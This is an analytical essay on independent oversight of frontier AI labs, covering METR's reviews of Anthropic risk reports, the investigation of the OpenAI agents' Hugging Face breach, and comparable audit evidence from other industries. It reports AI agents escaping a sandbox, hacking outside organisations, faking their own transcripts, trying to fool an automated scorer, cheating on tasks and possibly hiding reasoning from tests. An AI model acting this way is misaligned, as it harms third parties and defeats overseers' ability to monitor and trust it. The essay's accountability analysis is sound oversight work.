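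A reviewer starts from the dangers the lab has chosen to discuss. Anthropic's 2025 report described nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work, such as poisoning the training data of later models. A reviewer can point out an omission only if they think of it. In March 2026, METR pointed one out in Anthropic's argument that its model was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI developers. That argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. The 2025 report had listed the assumption that none did, but Anthropic dropped it from the new report.

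An independent assessment can follow the evidence into subjects the lab hasn't raised, but it takes longer. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the March review two weeks after receiving the report. Its investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would give priority to independent work, in which outsiders form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods in enough detail to see whether they work. Scientists elsewhere could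 form their own views and tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

Her argument is most convincing for open questions, such as whether a model would try to undermine human control. Labs also make narrower claims that are easier to check, for instance about how they trained a model or how their staff answered a survey. METR's reviews showed that Anthropic had got some of these claims wrong.

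### Mistakes that came to light

One mistake concerned how Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4. A model penalised in training for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought may learn to stop writing about it but keep misbehaving. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, including that it hadn't been trained this way. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

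METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. METR would have been less likely to catch a deliberate lie. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's answers, which METR was not allowed to reproduce.

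The episode is also relevant to the pilot, in which METR relied partly on the four companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A company can make such a statement in good faith and still be wrong.

A second mistake concerned the survey Anthropic used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

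Five of the sixteen participants had at first answered differently. Three had thought the replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify their answers before it published the model's system card, which disclosed their initial answers. In March, METR understood that all five had switched to a negative answer after the follow-up, but while preparing its May review, it learned that one had never directly done so. Anthropic had left this person out of the count of positive answers because it thought they were "clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests more accurate wording: fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

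METR found a more serious weakness in the questions, which Anthropic had shared with it privately. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. A heading in the survey referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

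Anthropic told METR about two other problems in correspondence but did not include them in its risk report. The first was that one of its experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological flaws and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws. The second was that a scan of Anthropic's training environments, which looked for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic check that these environments looked no worse than the others.

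Labs sometimes find problems while gathering evidence for an outsider. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

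The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk METR had reviewed in March. METR couldn't take the incident into account because Anthropic did not yet know about it, and access to a lab's files does little to help reviewers find events the lab has overlooked.

### Agreement for different reasons

METR has agreed in every review that the risk was low or very low. But it often relied on evidence from elsewhere, so its agreement alone makes Anthropic's arguments look better than they were.

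In 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some dangerous reasoning might be so simple that the model would not need to write it out. For example, the model might recognise a test and behave well without mentioning it. METR thought this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage, mostly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

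The same worry was stronger by March 2026. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR had found 19 runs in which the model cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment, but METR recorded its own view of that claim as "uncertain".

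METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities emerging. METR (2026) says it would have been less confident without this evidence. In May, it said it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

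This is good evidence about a model that is already in use. But most of it arrives after the release, too late to help a lab decide whether to release the model. It is also less useful for judging the next model. By May, Anthropic had built the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and METR pointed out that neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's own review covered it.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is one likely to affect the report's main conclusion. METR graded none as critical in its 2025 review or its March and May 2026 reviews. But it said in May that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some objections as critical if the answers had been too weak. The absence of critical objections therefore reflects METR's view of the model as well as the quality of Anthropic's argument.

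### Did Anthropic's models cross a warning threshold?

METR also objected that the February report focused on whether AI could fully automate research, because progress could become dangerously fast before then, for example if AI ran every experiment while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for automating AI research.

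METR reviewed two sections of the August report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but had little opportunity to check its facts. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

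METR had a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive internal data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. The disagreement about the threshold still matters, because a safety framework works only if the lab recognises when a model has crossed one.

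METR published its investigation of Anthropic's research on the same day. According to the Indian Express, its central estimate was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

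The investigation also revealed three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. thezvi explains that, with these models included, the trend no longer fits a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, although one could argue for that explanation from the public models alone. Outsiders who had only Anthropic's public releases could therefore have misread the trend even if every published score was accurate.

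Some of the other evidence is weaker. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR had cited its own randomised trials with software developers as reason to doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the company's overall progress, which had only doubled in speed, unless something other than staff productivity was limiting that progress.

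Anthropic did not dispute the broad findings. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety framework. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, had already judged from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's framework that the company appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

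### The five reviews compared

| Review | Evidence beyond the public report | View of Anthropic's conclusion | Main objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report; internal review; test data; written answers; one staff interview | Agreed | The model might hide simple reasoning and recognise tests | Anthropic revised the report; METR's significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and minor ones from 17 to 9 |
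| METR, March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages; draft internal review; answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed | Tests might miss misbehaviour; little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | Anthropic revised the report; METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
| METR, May 2026: automated research | Survey questions; internal review; some monitoring of the pace of research | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | The survey was too weak to rule out the danger | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |
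| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026: misalignment | Internal version of the report | Agreed, according to thezvi | Methodology, according to thezvi | METR made minor edits to its review after Anthropic's comments |
| METR, November 2026: automated research | Private version of the report; extensive internal data | Agreed | Models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis |

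The falling number of issues shows that Anthropic took the criticism seriously, but it is hard to interpret. Some of the issues in the final 2025 review were new, and METR withdrew other objections because of information the public has not seen. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR had wanted to know why before giving the improvement much weight. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR was satisfied and dropped the point, but readers don't know what the explanation was.

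In both March and May, METR published one review of the report it first received and another that took account of Anthropic's revisions. It recommends the first. Publishing both is useful because someone who saw only the corrected report and a shorter list of complaints would underestimate how much the lab had got wrong without outside help.

### How much Anthropic cut

METR assesses redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the lab's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affects its disagreements with the lab. In 2025, METR found that Anthropic had redacted relatively little and had marked each redaction in the text, and it thought the redactions were justified on balance. They included details of how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ across generations.

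METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two generations of models. The public report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing. The figure was not made public, and METR could not directly verify it.

In March 2026, METR thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR also found the stated reason for one redaction incomplete, because Anthropic cited only public safety and METR would have added operational security.

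A lab can also keep evidence private by leaving it out of the report entirely. The section on automated research in the February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, but it had no redactions for METR to assess. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. Because omissions, unlike redactions, aren't marked, counting redactions can make a report look more open than it is.

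Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's text. It made no cuts to the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026, and in March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in the November investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

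Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A trusted reviewer's summary may be enough when evidence clearly points one way, but the conclusion depends more on the reviewer's judgment when the evidence is ambiguous. Redacting ambiguous evidence therefore does more harm, and it prevents outside scientists from reading the evidence and forming their own views, as Cotra's standard requires.

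### Reviews by other outsiders

The record of OpenAI's review process for gpt-oss is less one-sided. OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and rejected, and METR's *Updates* shows that in October 2025 METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Readers can compare the two accounts to check whether OpenAI left out an awkward recommendation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and published the results in August 2025. A competitor has the expertise to find faults that a small nonprofit might miss. It also has a commercial interest in the result, and may go easy on a rival that is testing the competitor's models at the same time. These tests provide a second assessment of how a model behaves, but they don't show whether a lab's internal records support its risk report.

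Assessing the risks of chemical and biological weapons takes different expertise. METR says it lacks that expertise, and it did not review the two sections on these weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's agreement with other parts of the report therefore does not support a claim such as "no meaningful help with biological weapons". SecureBio took on the corresponding chapter of the August report, though Anthropic can veto what SecureBio publishes.

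Someone other than Anthropic's management could also choose the reviewer. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board, can request an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one and urges it to do so next time.

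## What the investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt mostly with harm that AI models might do. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate within weeks.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents found a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages and used it to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know who was running it.

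OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Its first account (OpenAI, 2026) named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said they had been looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database. It did not say when the attack happened, how many agents were involved, or that the agents had worked together. Three days later, AI executives were demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026).

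### Two days that became six

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no fee, as usual, and its free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000.

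The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, ending on 31 July. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of what agents wrote and did, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The full record of the agents' messages to each other arrived late on the final day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

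They then gave OpenAI a choice. It could supply enough data for them to check that nothing relevant was missing, or they could publish sooner and describe the gap. OpenAI chose the faster option because it expected collecting the data to take much longer.

On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gap in the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had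 sent them, and six more to a likely author.

The investigators' findings changed on their last visit, when they first learned that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after two days, they would have missed this and based their findings on less than a third of the relevant activity. They got data on the rest because they kept asking and OpenAI was willing to help. With a less cooperative company, investigators would need an agreement that gave them a right to the data.

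The tracing method suits outsiders because it compares two sets of records instead of relying on a company's assurance that it handed over everything. But OpenAI supplied both sets. It also copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights that might have let them delete messages. METR thinks deletions were unlikely but can't rule them out.

### AI agents as readers

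The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which three people could not read in six days. They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of their mistakes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as writing afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or really hard to understand.

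GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent gave a harmless-sounding label to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught one. A model from another developer might have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would probably have had to send raw transcripts to a competitor.

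The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board is better supported than the figure of about 700 attackers. A plain text search found 1,196 transcripts, which is close to the first figure, but the second depends on classifications by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR is less confident in its findings about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, though it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

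### Redactions and edits

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and details of how often the agents' software environments had reset.

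The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". The investigators say that the missing details about resets were not material, but they do not say this about the removed details of the model's training, which could help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI, which went beyond confidential information. They also knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR acknowledges that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by its substantive claims.

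The investigators' concern about future access was reasonable, since no outsider could have read the transcripts without an invitation. But it means OpenAI's control over that access influenced the text even where OpenAI cut nothing. This probably affected the tone most and the counts least. The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between 1 and 21 August, but readers can't check for this influence because they have only the final text. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are easier to judge in this respect, because METR also published its objections to the uncorrected versions.

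### How OpenAI's first account changed

The investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. Each ExploitGym task has a "flag", a piece of data that an agent must retrieve to prove it has broken in. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

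OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete, but it had some basis. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. What the explanation left out still matters for prevention, because protecting the answers better can stop agents from stealing them but won't stop agents from tampering with the records people need to find out what happened.

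| Question | OpenAI's account of 21 July | What the public knew by 26 August | Main source of the new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | No number | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR |
| How did they coordinate? | Not mentioned | They left messages in folder names, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others | OpenAI for the board; METR for the assignments |
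| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To get test solutions | Mainly to learn how to fool the scorer | METR |
| Did they tamper with evidence? | Not mentioned | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, all small tests as far as the investigators could tell | METR |
| Did any agent try to warn a person? | Not mentioned | The investigators found none that did; a handful briefly considered it | METR |
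| When did OpenAI notice? | Its security team found the activity; no date | An alert on 27 June did not stop the test; OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI |

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing some of the new information itself. Its staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026), three weeks before the outside report. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also includes the most embarrassing detail about the company's response. When a monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

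The outside investigators could not check that account. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR published its report on the same day as OpenAI but did not verify OpenAI's. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as an expert assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers.

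Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR's report summarises the prompt, which instructed each agent to use only one specific vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Unclear rules are therefore a poor explanation for the attack. Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

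### METR's proposal for incident investigations

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. They would first establish what happened, including whether the agents colluded, deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for causes in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address them.

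| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Outsiders get complete transcripts | They had nearly complete ones for 7 to 13 July by the third visit |
| Outsiders can interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Outsiders can search the training data | The agreed questions did not cover training |
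| Outsiders ask whether the incident is part of a pattern, and whether agents would do worse | Outside the agreed scope |
| Outsiders assess the planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |
| A full investigation may take weeks or months | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

The investigation established much about what the agents did, but little about why OpenAI's models were inclined to do it. METR expects roughly this from a quick first inquiry, which it suggests as a way to give the public basic facts before a full investigation is complete.

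Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely matched ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It probably had, because agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Better tasks would help, but models will also be given impossible tasks in ordinary use, and they need to give up without attacking anyone.

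The most important question left open is how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reports that it trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents had also been using improvised message boards during training since May, so the model may have practised some of what it later did during the test. METR had no mandate to examine this, and outsiders cannot do so without OpenAI's training data. METR's embedded assessment of an OpenAI training run, agreed in November, may let it ask similar questions.

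The investigators also couldn't test whether the main model would behave the same way again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was sensible after a break-in, and OpenAI's own researchers lost access too. But a company could cite security to keep outsiders from reproducing a failure. A future agreement could require the company to keep a copy of the model that investigators can run in a sealed environment.

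### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its own Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) explained that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the prompts told the models they had no access. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. The company was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

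Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation on 9 September, when it disclosed a fourth incident. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept going in much the same way when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The newest model may have originally stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

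Anthropic made these corrections before any outside report appeared, which shows that a lab can find serious faults in its own first account. But Anthropic already expected METR to examine the transcripts, and it's hard to tell how much that influenced its work. At both companies, the first explanation of the models' motives came within days and was milder than the later evidence supported. Early claims about why a model misbehaved are therefore weak evidence, even when the lab is honest.

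METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI was. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The two sides can extend the initial eight-week term. By late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project.

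Anthropic has published the full Claude Mythos 5 transcript from these incidents, so other researchers can test its interpretation. This would have been harder for OpenAI, which had more than a thousand transcripts full of details about how to break into its own and other companies' systems. But a few edited transcripts would have given outside researchers more evidence than 30 short quotations.

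The UK AI Security Institute could publish independently. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its hacking tests and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so its methods were open to criticism too.

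In October, Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and greater awareness of being tested, and only the first would be reassuring. Because the analyses are separate, readers can see where the two organisations differ. In the Hugging Face case, readers can't tell where OpenAI disagreed with the investigators or which of its comments the investigators accepted.

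### How much one case can establish

The Hugging Face breach was unusual because the victim was another company with its own records. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and later published a forensic analysis in which it counted about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret and was not the only source of information about it.

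A lab can more easily hide an incident that stays within its own systems. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package server between 26 June and 5 July. OpenAI did not mention this in its 21 July post but described it in August. If the agents had stopped there, the public might not have heard about it unless a law required OpenAI to report it.

The case shows that a lab can let outsiders read over a thousand raw transcripts and publish important findings within four weeks, but not how often labs would agree to this. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and the Hugging Face breach was much more public than most such incidents.

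It is also unclear exactly how much the public would have learned without METR and Redwood. OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time, and it says their work informed its report. The breach was also already public when they became involved, so OpenAI had less to lose by letting them investigate. An incident known only to the lab would be a harder test of its openness, because the lab could decide whether to disclose it at all.

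## Field evidence on audits and unpublished results in other industries

There are only a few frontier labs and hardly any full audits, so it is hard to measure the effect of outside scrutiny by comparing similar labs with and without independent audits. Researchers in other fields have had more to compare, including hundreds of factories in India and dozens of American drug trials.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

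In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors, factories and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

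Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
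3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

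Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

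Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones released cleaner waste water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed factories' behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator seldom threatened a factory with closure or cut off its power when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

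### What the experiment implies for AI evaluators

| Part of the Gujarat reform | Position at frontier AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the factory chooses the auditor | Labs choose their own evaluators |
| A central pool pays the auditor | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, while donors fund METR |
| A second body repeats a random sample of the work | No body routinely re-checks evaluators' work |
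| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Not part of the published agreements |

Labs most resemble the factories in their power to choose their evaluators. A lab that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time, just as a factory could. METR's outside funding doesn't remove that power. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the reform only as a package, so their experiment can't show how much outside funding achieves alone. They expected it to achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

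Weaker evidence from the same study suggests that re-checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy both helped. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at factories outside the new system, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

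Evaluators could try random re-checks, in which a second team repeats a sample of the first team's tests and neither the lab nor the first team knows in advance which ones. This wouldn't require changing who chooses or pays the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend an independently published analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. They also want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

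Re-checks are harder for AI because evaluators often have no agreed measurement. Two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, but no agreed standard settles a dispute between two evaluators over whether a model gives "meaningful help" with biological weapons. Random assignment is also less practical with a handful of labs and few qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit AI labs better than a new evaluator every year.

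The 80% reduction can't be used as a forecast for AI, because Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and there is no sign that AI evaluators do anything comparable. The experiment shows how much a conflict of interest can corrupt an audit system that has strict rules on paper, but it doesn't measure the effect of such conflicts on AI evaluation.

The auditors in Gujarat reported to the factories and the regulator, not to the public, and pollution still fell. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for making audits independent than for publishing their results. A confidential audit can change behaviour if someone who can impose penalties reads it. Where no regulator receives an AI audit, the lab's directors, customers and critics have to apply the pressure, and most of them can respond only to what they are allowed to read.

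### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

Medicine offers better evidence on what the public loses when results stay private. An American drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in an application for approval. It specifies its methods in advance and later gives the FDA the results, including raw data. Doctors, however, mostly learn about trials from journals.

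*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published trial results. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged some trials "questionable", for example because a drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

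| FDA's judgment of the trial | Number of trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the trial as positive, contrary to the FDA | No journal article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Someone who read every article would have seen 51 trials and thought 48 of them (94%) were positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment, the drug had failed on the trial's main outcome, but the article highlighted a more favourable result. Nine of those articles left out the failed result.

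The missing and altered results also made the drugs look more effective. The researchers measured each drug's effect as the difference in average score between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal had an average effect of 0.37, and those that did not had an average of 0.15. The published trials included about 73% of the patients. Weighting the two averages by patients gives almost exactly the overall effect that Turner and colleagues calculated from the FDA's files:

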